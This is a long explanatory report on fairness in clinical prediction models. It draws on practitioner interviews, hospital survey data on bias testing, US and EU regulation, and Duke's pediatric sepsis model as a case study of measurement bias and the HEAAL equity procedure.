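Deng and colleagues and Rakova and colleagues both interviewed only people who already worked on fairness or related problems. Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos (2025) left fairness out of their recruitment messages for *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* to avoid attracting only such people. They interviewed 26 practitioners about projects in 23 countries. Most worked in teams of four to 12 people. Some worked at universities and research laboratories, and several had worked on health care.

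Some participants knew little about fairness. One said he had never heard of it before. Another thought a model for COVID-19 data was fair if its overall accuracy exceeded 80%. The interviewers explained fairness to participants who were unfamiliar with it, so some later answers may reflect that explanation.

The table lists people and groups that individual participants mentioned. No single team necessarily had all of them.

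| Task | Who did it, according to participants |
|---|---|
| Setting requirements | Clients, supervisors, consultants or a finance department |
| Putting them into practice | Mostly developers and other technical staff |
| Checking them | Testers, developers or a business analyst |
| Guiding or approving decisions | Supervisors, project managers or government authorities |
| Waiving them | Nobody in particular |

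When asked who interpreted fairness requirements, nine participants described technical and subject experts, seven described teams that combined several roles, and four described managers or other leaders. Ten said their organisation had no official record of the requirements. One explained that everything happened in internal meetings, which means a colleague who joined later could not look up what the team had agreed.

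Few participants measured fairness directly. Three used explicit fairness metrics, 12 did little or no evaluation of fairness, and 11 relied on ordinary performance measures such as accuracy. Another table in the paper gives these figures as two, eight and 16, respectively.

The interviewers asked how teams weighed fairness against performance, usability and deadlines, but not who could waive a requirement. Sixteen of the 26 participants left fairness out of these trade-offs, six treated it as negotiable and four treated it as a core value. Sixteen also put missing features ahead of fairness. One AI researcher called fairness "the last priority" and put the deadline first. An engineer whose team tried to include more people with dark skin in its data said the team did not measure fairness because its big concern was performance.

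In many of these teams, fairness could go unaddressed without anyone deciding to drop it. One developer said there had been no trade-off because fairness was not a requirement. A few participants handled the conflict more openly. A computer vision engineer would deliver on time but tell the supervisor or customer which fairness problems remained, so that at least one other person knew about them. An AI consultant would extend the deadline if the data were not fair.

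Better tools did not solve the problem on their own. A data science manager who had worked in health care and other fields described an unusually thorough process. The team discussed fairness during planning, recorded its requirements, used several fairness metrics and wrote "model cards", which reported results by gender, age and region. Yet the manager said that fairness would lose priority unless someone had explicitly made it a product requirement. The team could therefore find a disparity and still put a deadline ahead of correcting it.

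Boufaied and colleagues found no meaningful differences between roles, levels of seniority or regions, and concluded that the problem is structural and affects the whole industry. Twenty-six interviews are too few to rule out such differences, but the results make it less likely that the difficulties Deng and colleagues described are limited to large American companies. Boufaied and colleagues recommended training, written requirements and a policy that states in advance which goal takes priority when fairness conflicts with another goal. Such a policy would be especially useful because someone would have to approve it, and a team that wanted an exception would have to ask for one.

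### What hospitals and universities could use

Bridging probably transfers best, because a hospital has the same gap between the people who know the patients and the people who build the model. In a bachelor's thesis, *Who Cares About Fairness*, Biedma Nunez (2022) gave 30 machine learning practitioners medical tasks such as predicting readmission within 30 days. Twenty-six wanted to work closely with subject experts or clients while exploring the data, and the four who did not mention this were students and researchers. This is weak evidence that many data scientists would welcome a joint meeting with clinicians. Arranging one may be harder than in a company, where members of a product team work on the same product every week. A clinician has to find time between patients, and the developer may work for another organisation.

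Hospitals and universities also have compulsory procedures to which fairness questions could be added, such as privacy and research ethics reviews. The company's privacy form worked because every product had to pass it before launch. Many university models never launch, as the Dutch review suggested. For these, an ethics application or a journal's submission form would be a more realistic place for the questions. However, researchers often complete ethics applications early, and their target variable may change afterwards, as it did twice at CarCorp. Neither form would provide for monitoring once a hospital starts to use the model.

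The pressure to release a product every week applies less directly outside technology companies, but unrewarded work has the same effect. At a university that mainly rewards publications, a researcher who spends a month on subgroup evaluation could face the same penalty as an engineer whose company doesn't reward fairness work. A hospital might justify the time more easily because it can treat a disparity as a patient safety problem, which its managers already have to answer for.

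The participants in Deng and colleagues' study had already taken up fairness work when they were interviewed. Their tactics show what employees with motivation but little authority can do, but not how to start fairness work in a team without such an employee. A hospital that copies the co-evaluation meetings would therefore also have to make someone responsible for calling them and give that person paid time to prepare.

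## Hospitals that buy their models, and the rules that bind them

A hospital that buys a model can't easily bring the model's developers into a regular meeting with clinicians. The vendor has already chosen the target variable and the training data, often with other patients in mind. The hospital decides whether to buy the model, where to set the threshold and what to do with the scores.

In 2024, 80% of American hospitals with predictive models used models from the company that supplied their electronic health records, 52% used models from other vendors, and 50% had built some themselves. These figures come from *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI* (2025), a brief by the federal Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which certifies record systems.

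### Thirteen academic medical centres

For *Equity and AI Governance at Academic Medical Centers*, Nong, Hamasha and Platt (2024) interviewed 17 informatics officers, data directors and AI leads at 13 American centres between October 2022 and January 2023. They saved their questions about inequity for the end of each interview to see who would raise the subject unprompted.

People from nine centres mentioned concern about equity or bias, but only four centres made equity a priority when deciding which models to use and how. Only one interviewee used the word "racism". The centres that prioritised equity generally did so because of one person's interest or dedication. They have the same weakness as the technology companies that relied on volunteers.

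Most interviewees who discussed equity treated it as a property of the model, looking at its training data, its inputs and its accuracy for different groups. One asked developers why they had included variables that could stand in for race or income. Fewer considered what the hospital would do with the scores. An interviewee whose centre had reviewed a no-show model said the concern was about double-booking, not the inputs. The patients the model identified lacked transport or needed a wheelchair, and double-booking would make things worse for them. A buyer can notice this problem without seeing any code, and the vendor may not know how each customer will use the scores.

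At one centre, the data scientists had a fixed list of questions for every model. They checked whether inputs such as postcodes acted as proxies for race, and worked with the centre's health equity office. If a model did worse for one group, they had to ask whether the cause was a difference in health or a difference in care. Of the arrangements in the study, this comes closest to making someone responsible for fairness, although the interviewee did not say who could reject a model.

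Even these centres were short of staff. One interviewee put the staff at about half of a statistician's time, plus some of their own and a colleague's. Several worried more about small hospitals, which one said "typically just take the vendor package". Another interviewee said their vendor did not require customers to check whether a model had improved care.

Thirteen centres are too few to estimate how common any of this is, and clinicians or hospital lawyers might have described the same centres differently. But academic centres tend to have more data scientists than other hospitals, so equity reviews are probably rarer elsewhere.

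### How many hospitals test for bias

A vendor's own results may not hold at another hospital. *Moving beyond the benchmarks* gives the example of a sepsis model from Epic, which supplies medical record systems. In an outside test, the model scored 0.63, far below the advertised figure, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues (2025) used the American Hospital Association's 2023 survey of 2,425 hospitals to measure how often hospitals test their predictive models. According to *New study analyzes hospitals' use of AI-assisted predictive tools* (McDill, 2025), 65% of the hospitals used such models. Of those, 61% had tested them for accuracy on their own data and 44% had tested them for bias.

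Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* reports that hospitals that built their own models were more likely to test them. The researchers attribute this to the similar skills needed to build and test a model. Hospitals with high profit margins also tested more. Testing is therefore least common at the hospitals that depend most on vendors' claims. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says* lists the researchers' suggested reasons for not testing, including cost, a lack of technical capacity or financial incentives, and a belief that it isn't required.

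ONC's brief on the 2024 survey reports that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI and that 74% of those tested for bias. The difference between this 74% and the 44% does not measure improvement, because the two figures count different things. Hospitals could report testing all, most, some, few or none of their models. The 44% counts only hospitals that tested all or most of them, while the 74% also includes those that tested some or a few. The brief gives both measures for both years.

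| Hospitals that tested for bias | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| At least a few models | 73% | 74% |
| All or most models | 44% | 57% |
| All or most models, hospitals in a multi-hospital system | 46% | 62% |
| All or most models, independent hospitals | 30% | 31% |

The share of hospitals doing any testing hardly changed, but the share testing all or most of their models rose by 13 percentage points. The rise is statistically significant, and hospitals answered the same question in both years. Independent hospitals did not show this improvement. One decision at a hospital group's head office can change the answers of many hospitals, so the rise may reflect fewer separate decisions than it seems to.

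The answers are self-reported. The form gives equal false positive rates across races as an example of a bias test, but a hospital that made a much cruder comparison could give the same answer as one that ran that test. The response rate also fell from 58% to 51%. ONC weighted the answers to correct for this, but weighting can't account for every difference between hospitals that reply and hospitals that don't.

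In 2024, 74% of hospitals said they had tested at least a few models for bias and 21% answered "don't know", which leaves at most about 5% that could have said they had tested none. The person chosen as most knowledgeable about health IT, typically the chief information officer, filled in the survey, so about a fifth of these respondents could not say whether anyone had looked for bias.

*Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) has the most recent figures on use. In 2025, 69% of hospitals used predictive AI and 77% used generative AI, which produces text and other content. The 69% includes models that run outside the record system and counts "don't know" as not using AI, whereas ONC left those answers out. The difference from ONC's earlier 71% therefore doesn't show that use fell. The paper gives no figures for bias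 testing, although the American Hospital Association's *2025 AHA Annual Survey Information Technology Supplement* (2025) includes questions about it.

### Five bodies accountable for one task

In 2024 the survey also asked who was accountable for evaluating models, and hospitals could choose any of five answers. The most common was a committee for AI or predictive models (66%), followed by heads of divisions or departments (60%), another committee such as one for clinical decision support (56%), a senior executive (55%) and IT staff (41%). Only 3% chose none of them, while 74% chose more than one, including a quarter that chose four and 13% that chose all five.

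ONC compares this favourably with banking, where front-line staff, risk managers and internal auditors all check a bank's models. The American Hospital Association's *4 Actions to Close Hospitals’ Predictive AI Gap* (2025) likewise advises hospitals to set up multidisciplinary oversight early. An analyst can run a subgroup evaluation, but a clinician has to say what a missed case means for the patient, and someone with a budget has to pay for a correction. Involving several parties also makes it easier to combine inside knowledge with independence, the two qualities Thompson wanted in an overseer.

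The comparison with banking holds only if each body has a different job. A bank's auditors check the work of the other two bodies. A hospital that ticks five boxes may have divided the work just as carefully, or it may have five bodies that each expect another to do the test. The five also can't all have the final say on the same model.

Almost every hospital could name someone accountable for evaluation, but many could not say whether an evaluation for bias had taken place. These "don't know" answers are only weak evidence that responsibility is diffuse, because a chief information officer might not hear about tests that a committee runs competently.

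The hospital association sells the survey data, so researchers could check whether hospitals that name four or five bodies test more of their models, or answer "don't know" more often, than hospitals that name one. They would have to compare hospitals of similar size and wealth, since large systems probably have both more committees and more analysts. A better study would separately ask two people at the same hospital who ran the last bias test and who can suspend a model, and would count the models the hospital changed or withdrew after a test. The American Hospital Association (2026) kept the tick-box question in its latest survey, so another year of answers would not settle the matter.

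### The hospital's duty under Section 1557

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, the American health reform law of 2010, prohibits discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money, including nearly every hospital. A 2024 regulation, 45 CFR 92.210, applies this prohibition to "patient care decision support tools", meaning anything a hospital uses to support clinical decisions, from a paper flowchart to a machine learning model.

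The regulation has three parts. A hospital must not use such a tool to discriminate on the basis of race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability. It must make ongoing, reasonable efforts to identify tools that use any of these characteristics as an input. It must also make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination from each tool it identifies. The second and third parts took effect on 1 May 2025.

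These duties all fall on the hospital, and a vendor has none under this regulation unless it receives federal health funding itself. Yet the hospital may need the vendor's help to learn what a tool's inputs are. When the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued the regulation, it said that a hospital with reason to suspect a tool should consult public sources or ask the developer, but the regulation does not require the developer to answer. HHS also said that it would judge a hospital's efforts partly by the hospital's size and resources, what the developer had told it about possible discrimination, and whether it had a process for evaluating tools.

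A hospital that identifies tools by their inputs can miss a problem with the target variable. The care-management score used age and sex, so a hospital would have had to put it on the list, but it did not use race. A hospital that then checked only for discrimination by age and sex would have missed the racial disparity. The general prohibition still covers race, but a hospital that never compares racial groups is unlikely to learn that it has a problem.

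The regulation was still in force in autumn 2026, but the government has narrowed a related one. KFF's *HHS's Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026) describes a new HHS rule under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which prohibits racial discrimination by recipients of federal money. HHS no longer uses disparate impact to establish discrimination under Title VI. A policy has a disparate impact when it looks neutral but harms one group more. Section 1557 takes its prohibition of racial discrimination from Title VI, but it is unclear how far the change affects the duty to make reasonable efforts. Hospitals may now see less legal risk in unintended disparities, which probably make up most of the disparities in prediction models.

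### The vendor's duty to disclose

Until the end of 2026, another federal rule gives hospitals some of the information they need. Certified record systems support care at more than 96% of American hospitals, according to Health IT Answers' *HHS Finalizes Rule to Advance Health IT Interoperability and Algorithm Transparency*. Since January 2025, a vendor that supplies a predictive tool with such a system has had to make 31 facts about the tool available to users, including who built and paid for it, which patients it is meant for, what data it was trained on, how well it performs, its known risks, and plans for monitoring it. The vendor must also have a process for managing those risks. One aim of the rule was to let users judge whether a tool was fair.

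Under this disclosure rule, the vendor has to describe its model, and under Section 1557, the hospital has to act on what it learns. But the vendor's duty covers only tools it supplies as part of a certified system, as Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026) explains. A hospital that buys a model from a separate company may get much less information. A description of how the model performed elsewhere also doesn't replace a test on the hospital's own patients.

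In October 2026, ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), a final rule known as HTI-5, abolished both the disclosure and the risk management requirements, effective 28 December 2026. ONC had proposed to remove 34 of its 60 certification criteria and removed 14, but it kept its proposal to end the disclosure requirements.

Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a commentary on the rule, summarises ONC's reasons for the removal: clinicians rarely opened the descriptions while treating patients, the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and algorithm safety was a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the federal nondiscrimination rule. A large majority of public comments opposed it. Some commenters argued that the descriptions' real readers were the hospital teams that buy models and oversee their safety.

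That objection is convincing, because a committee deciding whether to buy a model can use a list of its training data, even if a nurse on a night shift cannot. ONC's appeal to other regulators is weaker. The FDA does not review many of these tools, and the nondiscrimination rule puts its duties on the hospital, which now loses a source of the information it needs to comply. It is uncertain how much hospitals will lose, since vendors may keep publishing the descriptions voluntarily. The 2025 and 2026 surveys include a question about how many of its models a hospital has this information for, so later surveys could show whether the number falls.

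Hospitals have asked for the opposite change. The Federation of American Hospitals (2026) accepts that providers are responsible for the care they give, but wants developers of commercial products to be accountable too if their tools cause bias or other harm. In June 2026 the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, launched a certification for the responsible use of AI (HIT Consultant, 2026). The certification is for health care organisations, so it also adds to what buyers do rather than to what vendors must tell them.

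### Provider and deployer in the European Union

The EU's AI Act of 2024 gives duties to both the provider, the organisation that develops a system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, the organisation that uses it. Most of the duties apply to high-risk systems. These include systems for emergency triage and AI in medical devices that need an outside safety assessment, a category that covers much of the software doctors use for diagnosis or treatment decisions.

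The provider of a high-risk system must examine its data for biases that could harm people's health or lead to illegal discrimination. It must manage the system's risks, keep technical documentation, monitor the system after sale and correct it if it breaks the rules. It must also write instructions that give the system's accuracy and, where appropriate, its performance for specific groups.

The deployer must follow those instructions and monitor the system. It must assign human oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it, which comes close to requiring an owner. Where it controls the input data, it must make sure the data are relevant and representative enough. If it has reason to think the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, it must tell the provider and the authorities and stop using the system.

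The hospital therefore needs the provider's instructions, and the provider needs to know how the system performs on the hospital's patients. But the Act does not explicitly require deployers to compare results between groups. If the instructions don't mention such a comparison, a hospital could monitor the system as instructed and never find the disparity that would oblige the hospital to stop using it. Public hospitals must assess the effects on fundamental rights before they use a triage system, but this duty does not extend to systems that are high-risk only because they are medical devices.

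The Act could also discourage hospitals from correcting the models they buy. A deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the provider's duties, so a hospital that retrained a model to reduce a disparity might have to meet all of them.

As of late 2026, these duties do not yet apply to AI in medical devices. The Act originally set them to start on 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing that date to August 2028 at the latest, and in December 2025 it proposed that most of these requirements should no longer apply directly to medical devices. For triage systems, the original date was 2 August 2026, which the Commission proposed postponing to December 2027 at the latest.

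### A suspected disparity in a model the hospital cannot inspect

Suppose the hospital in the opening example bought its readmission model from its record-system vendor. A nurse notices that patients who need an interpreter seldom get home visits. The hospital discharges 400 such patients a year. It can't see the model's code, but it has a record of each patient's score, readmissions and language.

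An analyst can start with the bias measures used in *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models*, which work for any algorithm and which a hospital can calculate routinely. Suppose a hospital had 600 patients come back within 30 days over the past year. The model had flagged 378 of the 540 who did not need an interpreter (70%) and 27 of the 60 who did (45%). With only 60 patients in one group, the true gap could plausibly be from 12 to 38 percentage points, but it is unlikely to be zero.

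The analyst then has to check whether the visits distorted the result. Some visits to flagged patients prevented a readmission, and those patients drop out of the count although the model may have been right about them. If visits help patients with interpreters more than others, the model will look worse for that group than it is. The hospital can avoid this problem if it ran the model silently for a few months before the visits began, by using those scores, since nobody acted on them.

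Comparing patients with the same score helps to locate the cause. If those who need an interpreter return more often than others with that score, the model underestimates their risk. If they return equally often, a given score indicates the same risk in both groups, and more of the interpreter group may fall just below the threshold. The vendor would have to correct the model, but the hospital set the threshold.

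The hospital should also check the data it sends to the model. For example, its symptom questionnaire might exist only in English, and the model might treat a blank form as a report of no symptoms. Translating the questionnaire could then narrow the gap without the vendor's help.

After that, the hospital needs the vendor to explain what the model predicts, which inputs it uses, how it handles missing values, whose records it was trained on and whether anyone tested it by language. Because this vendor supplies the record system, some of the answers should be in the disclosures it must provide until 28 December 2026. A hospital would be wise to save a copy before then, because afterwards it will depend on its contract and the vendor's goodwill. Nonalgorithmic recommends writing the 31 facts into the purchase agreement and requiring them again with every update. A large hospital group can probably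 insist on this more easily than an independent hospital.

The contract should also cover what happens after a bad result, because information alone does not oblige the vendor to change anything. It could set a deadline for the vendor to investigate and let the hospital leave without penalty if the disparity remains. Otherwise the vendor may reply that the model works as intended, as UnitedHealth did about the care-management score.

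The hospital is still discharging patients while it waits for the vendor, and Section 1557 requires it to make reasonable efforts whether or not the vendor replies. HHS has long treated poor access for people with limited English as a matter of national origin. A nurse could phone all 400 patients after discharge, about eight a week. Lowering the threshold for everyone would also find more of them but would require more visits. The hospital could also switch the model off, though it would have to check whether its old way of choosing patients was any fairer.

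The hospital should keep a record of its findings and of what staff did about them. Such records proved useful when Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, piloted AI tools to review requests for treatment. Nonalgorithmic reports that the AI approved 62% of requests in Texas, and that the total rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed the rest. Medicare's figures therefore showed, without anyone inspecting the vendors' code, that clinicians had approved more than half of the requests that the AI had not.

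Each of these steps needs a named person. The hospital needs an analyst to repeat the comparison, a medical director who can suspend the model, and someone, perhaps the purchasing manager, to get answers from the vendor. Even in a hospital that ticked all five boxes in the survey, the nurse might not know whom to tell.

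## Duke's childhood sepsis model and a written equity procedure for hospitals

A hospital that builds its own model can choose the target variable and inspect all the code, but it can still overlook a source of bias. This happened at Duke Health in North Carolina, where Mark Sendak's data science team has built more than 20 AI tools. The team checked its childhood sepsis model for racial and ethnic bias from the start, but for nearly three years it missed one way that bias could get in.

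In sepsis, the body overreacts to an infection and damages its own organs. About 75,000 American children develop it each year, and nearly 10% of them die. Antibiotics work well if doctors give them early, but the first signs, such as a fever and a fast heart rate, also occur with a common cold.

Sendak began the project in autumn 2019 with Emily Sterrett, a pediatric emergency physician at Duke. The study of the care-management score had made the team wary of convenient data, so they spent a month defining sepsis by vital signs and laboratory results instead of billing codes, which are easier to get but often incomplete. The finished model would assess every child every 15 minutes. Tradeoffs reports that after each change, the team tested whether the model found sepsis equally well in children of different races and ethnicities. In June 2022, Sterrett saw a first version, which identified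 children in the hospital who had sepsis but did not yet predict who would develop it.

That autumn Ganga Moorthy, a fellow in Duke's paediatric infectious diseases programme, presented her research to the team. She had found that doctors took longer to order blood tests for Hispanic children who turned out to have sepsis than for White children. She suspected that doctors took White children's illnesses more seriously, or that families had to wait for interpreters. She hoped the model would help explain the delays, because it used mostly objective measurements. But Sendak realised that some of those measurements existed only once a doctor had ordered them, and he asked how the team could have missed this.

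### How a late test can look like a late illness

Suppose two children with sepsis arrive at 14:00 with the same symptoms. One family speaks English and the other speaks Spanish. The child from the Spanish-speaking family waits two hours longer for a blood test, the upper end of the one to two hours that Sendak had in mind. Each test takes an hour, and sepsis appears in the hospital's records when the result arrives. The other times in the table are illustrative.

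| | First child | Second child |
|---|---|---|
| Arrives with sepsis | 14:00 | 14:00 |
| Doctor orders the blood test | 14:30 | 16:30 |
| Sepsis appears in the records | 15:30 | 17:30 |
| Biased model raises an alert | 15:00 | 17:00 |
| Warning before the recorded time | 30 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Time from arrival to alert | 1 hour | 3 hours |

With an assessment every 15 minutes, the training data contain eight more "no sepsis" labels for the second child, although the children are equally ill. If the model's inputs include ethnicity, language, or a correlate such as postcode, it can learn to treat the same heart rate as less urgent in a Hispanic child, even though the labels differ because of a delay in care rather than biology.

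A subgroup evaluation against the same records would show no problem, because the delay affects the test data as much as the training data. In those records, the model detects sepsis in both children and gives 30 minutes' warning each time. The care-management score similarly looked fair when the researchers compared only costs.

The evaluation could even penalise a better model. If a model raised an alert for both children at 15:00, the second child's alert would come two and a half hours before any sepsis appeared in the records. A data scientist who counted alerts more than two hours early as false alarms would mark that alert as a mistake.

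Measuring from arrival instead would expose the problem, but someone first has to suspect the recorded times are unreliable. The data record when a doctor ordered a test, not when the doctor should have ordered it. Recognizing the difference requires clinical experience, or an epidemiologist's habit of asking whether an error is larger in one group. Sterrett worked in the emergency department and had been on the project from the beginning, so having a clinician on the team was not enough. Like the doctors who referred patients to care management, she saw one patient at a time, whereas Moorthy had compared groups.

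Late tests can also leave a model with too little information. Prasad, Aydemir and colleagues (2023), in *Diagnostic suspicion bias and machine learning*, point out that doctors order tests when they already suspect an illness. A sepsis model therefore has the most data on patients who worry their doctors and the least on patients whose sepsis they have overlooked. Depending on how it handles missing results, the model may score the overlooked patients as low risk. A doctor reassured by that score may delay the test even longer, which the researchers call an "awareness deadlock". They cite a review of 107 predictive algorithms, none of which took into account that the presence of a measurement is itself informative.

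They propose instead using only information that staff collect before any tests. For adults at Massachusetts General Hospital, a model based on age, gender and vital signs at triage scored 0.77 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Adding three yes-or-no questions and a history of major illness raised it to 0.83. The researchers found no significant bias by ethnicity in the version with questions, but Hispanic patients made up 10% or less of each group at the main hospital, so bias against them would have been hard to detect. The questions could also bring back the original problem if staff need an interpreter to get the answers.

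### Two more months of testing

Sendak's team spent another two months checking whether its model had learned the delay. Tradeoffs (2023) reports that it had not, and that the model predicted sepsis as early for Hispanic children as for others. Sendak's best guess was that Duke had treated too few children with sepsis for the model to pick up the pattern. He did not find this comforting, because the same kind of delay could affect other models.

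His explanation also weakens the reassuring result. If there were too few cases for the model to learn the delay, there may have been too few for the team to detect a small difference in its predictions. The podcast does not give the number of cases or the margin of error.

In the Duke poster *Evaluation of a Digital Phenotype for the Early Recognition of Pediatric Sepsis*, Prizant, Saleh and colleagues applied the hospital's definition of sepsis to 28,399 admissions of children between November 2016 and April 2023. Of these, 3,104 admissions met the definition, including 414 of Hispanic children. The definition is broad, and only 18% of the admissions that met it also had a billing code for sepsis. In all, 718 admissions had such a code. If 13% of those were of Hispanic children, as in the whole sample, there would be only about 93.

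Hispanic children also made up 13% of the admissions that met Duke's definition. This suggests the definition does not leave them out, but it does not show whether they met it as early as other children.

More data would make the test more reliable, but it would also make the model more likely to learn the delay. Researchers elsewhere have already combined emergency department records from five health systems for *Derivation and Validation of Predictive Models for Early Pediatric Sepsis*. Sterrett hopes to share Duke's model with other hospitals, and any hospital that retrains it on more patients would have to check it again.

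In June 2023 the model was going through final tests and approvals, and Duke planned to switch it on that summer. The undated poster still lists two unfinished steps: a silent trial, in which the model runs without staff seeing its output, and use at the bedside. It also mentions a planned comparison with the Phoenix criteria, a definition of childhood sepsis published in January 2024, so the poster probably dates from after the planned launch. It is unclear whether Duke's doctors now use the model.

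Even a fair model may not help patients much. *Clinical Decision Support for Septic Shock in the Emergency Department* (2025) reports a randomised trial of a similar tool in four children's emergency departments. Clinicians accepted the tool, but it did not change patients' outcomes, according to an interview in the University of Colorado School of Medicine's *3 Qs for QI*. The interviewees noted that these departments already treated sepsis well, so a tool might do more where care is slower.

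### A discovery that depended on a meeting

Duke's team was motivated and skilled and had time to test, but apparently no one on it had the job of asking how each measurement got into the records and whether that differed between groups. Tradeoffs describes the meeting with Moorthy as unexpected. If she had presented her findings a year later, the model might already have been in use.

Sendak now wants a more diverse team that includes anthropologists, sociologists, patients and community members. Such a team is more likely to include someone who knows about the wait for interpreters. But a larger team does not by itself make anyone responsible for raising the issue. A written procedure could help by assigning someone that job.

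Sendak helped write an equity procedure for hospitals through the Health AI Partnership, a group of health systems and other organisations. The partnership started in April 2022 with money from the Gordon and Betty Moore Foundation, according to the Duke Institute for Health Innovation's *Health AI Partnership (HAIP) Inaugural Workshop*. The foundation also supports some of Tradeoffs' reporting, including these episodes. The partnership interviewed 89 people, including 13 experts in AI ethics and bias, but found no consensus on how to assess a model's effect on health inequities. *Empowering US healthcare delivery organizations* describes the workshop on that question that the partnership then held for 77 people in February 2023, a few months after Moorthy's presentation.

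The result was Health Equity Across the AI Lifecycle (HEAAL), which Kim, Hasan and colleagues (2024) present in *Development and preliminary testing of Health Equity Across the AI Lifecycle (HEAAL)*. The 18 authors include Sendak and other Duke staff, researchers from several universities and the Mayo Clinic, two members of a law firm and a community representative from Durham, where Duke is based.

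Duke's sepsis model was one of three case studies and the template for the other two, which participants discussed at the workshop. Those were NewYork-Presbyterian's model for postpartum depression and a model from the Parkland Center for Clinical Innovation in Texas that sorts patients into groups. Duke's staff then tested two drafts of HEAAL on the sepsis model. The data scientists found that the first draft made them repeat analyses. They also wanted its instructions to "engage" a particular person changed to "seek approval from" that person. Engaging a medical director could mean sending an email, while seeking approval gives the director a decision to make.

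### What HEAAL contains

HEAAL assesses a model in five domains. Accountability means specific people oversee possible harms. Fairness means the model and the care around it work equitably for disadvantaged patients. Fitness for purpose means the model suits the problem. Reliability and validity mean it performs consistently and accurately. Transparency means staff and patients can learn how the model works and what its risks are. The partnership dropped a sixth domain, policy and regulation, because no single set of procedures could cover every use and every American jurisdiction.

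The procedures cover eight decision points, from choosing a problem to withdrawing the model. There are 37 procedures for an existing model and 34 for a new one. The table's counts come from a presentation by Kim and Sendak (2024), *Health Equity Across the AI Lifecycle (HEAAL)*. The roles come from an earlier version of the paper (Kim, Hasan and colleagues, 2023), which had one more procedure at the fourth point and one fewer at the sixth.

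| Decision point | Procedures: existing model | Procedures: new model | Roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Choose a problem | 2 | 2 | Strategic, operational, clinical, patient |
| 2. Define the model's scope and use | 13 | 5 | All six |
| 3. Set measures of success | 2 | 2 | Strategic, operational, clinical |
| 4. Design the workflow | 4 | 4 | Strategic, operational, clinical, regulatory, patient |
| 5. Test safety, efficacy and equity | 6 | 11 | Operational, clinical, technical, patient |
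| 6. Put the model into use | 4 | 4 | Operational, clinical, technical, regulatory, patient |
| 7. Monitor it | 3 | 3 | Operational, technical, patient |
| 8. Update or withdraw it | 3 | 3 | Operational, clinical, technical, patient |

Senior leaders, such as a chief executive or medical director, fill the strategic roles. Those in operational roles include nursing supervisors and other managers. Technical roles are filled mainly by data scientists, and those in regulatory roles include lawyers and governance committees. A project manager and a "clinical champion", a clinician who leads the project, take part throughout.

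The overview lists several roles at each decision point but doesn't mark any one of them as accountable. Senior leaders take part in the first four decision points and none of the last four. They are the most likely to have the power to switch a model off, yet they are not listed at the point where the team decides whether to do so. A hospital that adopts HEAAL should add the name of the person who makes that decision.

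### One procedure applied to the sepsis model

One of the procedures is to check the training data for measurement bias, which arises when data are less accurate for some groups than for others. For a new model, this check belongs to the fifth decision point. Duke's team might have carried it out as follows.

At the first decision point, the team would have read research on inequities in childhood sepsis and talked to clinicians, community members and patient navigators, who help patients find their way through the health system. A nurse or a Spanish-speaking parent might have mentioned the wait for an interpreter. At the second point, a data scientist would have looked for that problem in Duke's records by comparing the time from arrival to the first blood test for different groups. Before anyone trained the model, the team would probably have found the delay that Moorthy described.

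At the fifth point, the data scientists would have traced the sepsis label back to the measurements behind it and flagged that it depended on a test Hispanic children got later. Clinicians could then have chosen an earlier sign, perhaps the first abnormal temperature or heart rate, to mark the start of the illness. The data scientists would have corrected the dates, retrained the model and repeated the subgroup evaluation, this time measuring from arrival. A silent trial on current patients would have followed.

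The procedure only works if somebody mentions the right problem. If nobody had brought up interpreters or slow testing, the team could have completed every step and recorded that it found no measurement bias. But the team would have had to ask about measurement bias at a set time, instead of waiting for a chance meeting. Duke's staff already knew about the delay when they tried out HEAAL, so their trial could not show whether the procedure would have led them to it.

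Kim and colleagues also separate a model's fairness from its effect on health. Suppose the corrected model raises an alert for both children at 14:30, but the second child's family still waits an hour for an interpreter before treatment starts. The care is then unfair even though the model is fair. A useful model can also seem unfair if doctors have missed a disease more often in one group, because correct alerts for that group look like false alarms in the old records. To find out whether the alerts are correct, the hospital has to offer proper tests to everyone the model flags.

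### Evidence, cost and smaller hospitals

Duke's trials tested whether staff could follow HEAAL but did not test whether it made care fairer. The teams at NewYork-Presbyterian and Parkland planned to apply it to their own models and publish the results. All three organisations had built their own models, whereas most hospitals buy theirs. A hospital that buys a model checks for measurement bias at the second decision point instead, and needs the vendor's training data to do so, which the vendor may not share.

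The project manager who tested the second draft found it a lot of work but manageable. But that manager worked at an institute with its own data scientists, and the team had already spent two months on one possible bias in one model. At that rate, working through one suspected bias in each of 20 tools, one after another, would take the team more than three years.

Kim and colleagues acknowledge that hospitals cannot apply all of HEAAL to every model without significant support. Each hospital also has to repeat the assessment, because a model that reduces inequity in one place may increase it in another. Kim and colleagues want federal agencies to support local reviews, and they want higher payments for AI products that a hospital has rigorously assessed and found to advance equity. Otherwise, they warn, hospitals may avoid AI even where it would help patients. Sendak made a similar complaint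 to Tradeoffs about the rules regulators had proposed by 2023. The government had spent $35 billion on getting doctors and hospitals to adopt electronic records, but the proposals on biased algorithms came with no money.

Kim and colleagues also worry that hospitals could use HEAAL as a "rubber stamp", for example by assessing only the patients for whom a model works well. They suggest independent registries, like those for clinical trials, where hospitals would register each assessment and report their progress. If someone checked the entries, it would be easier to spot a hospital that changed its plan after seeing the results.

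A hospital with a tenth of Duke's admissions and a similar mix of patients would have about 41 cases among Hispanic patients in six and a half years, even under Duke's broad definition of sepsis. That is too few to reliably detect a small difference, however many analysts the hospital could afford, so small hospitals would have to pool their results.

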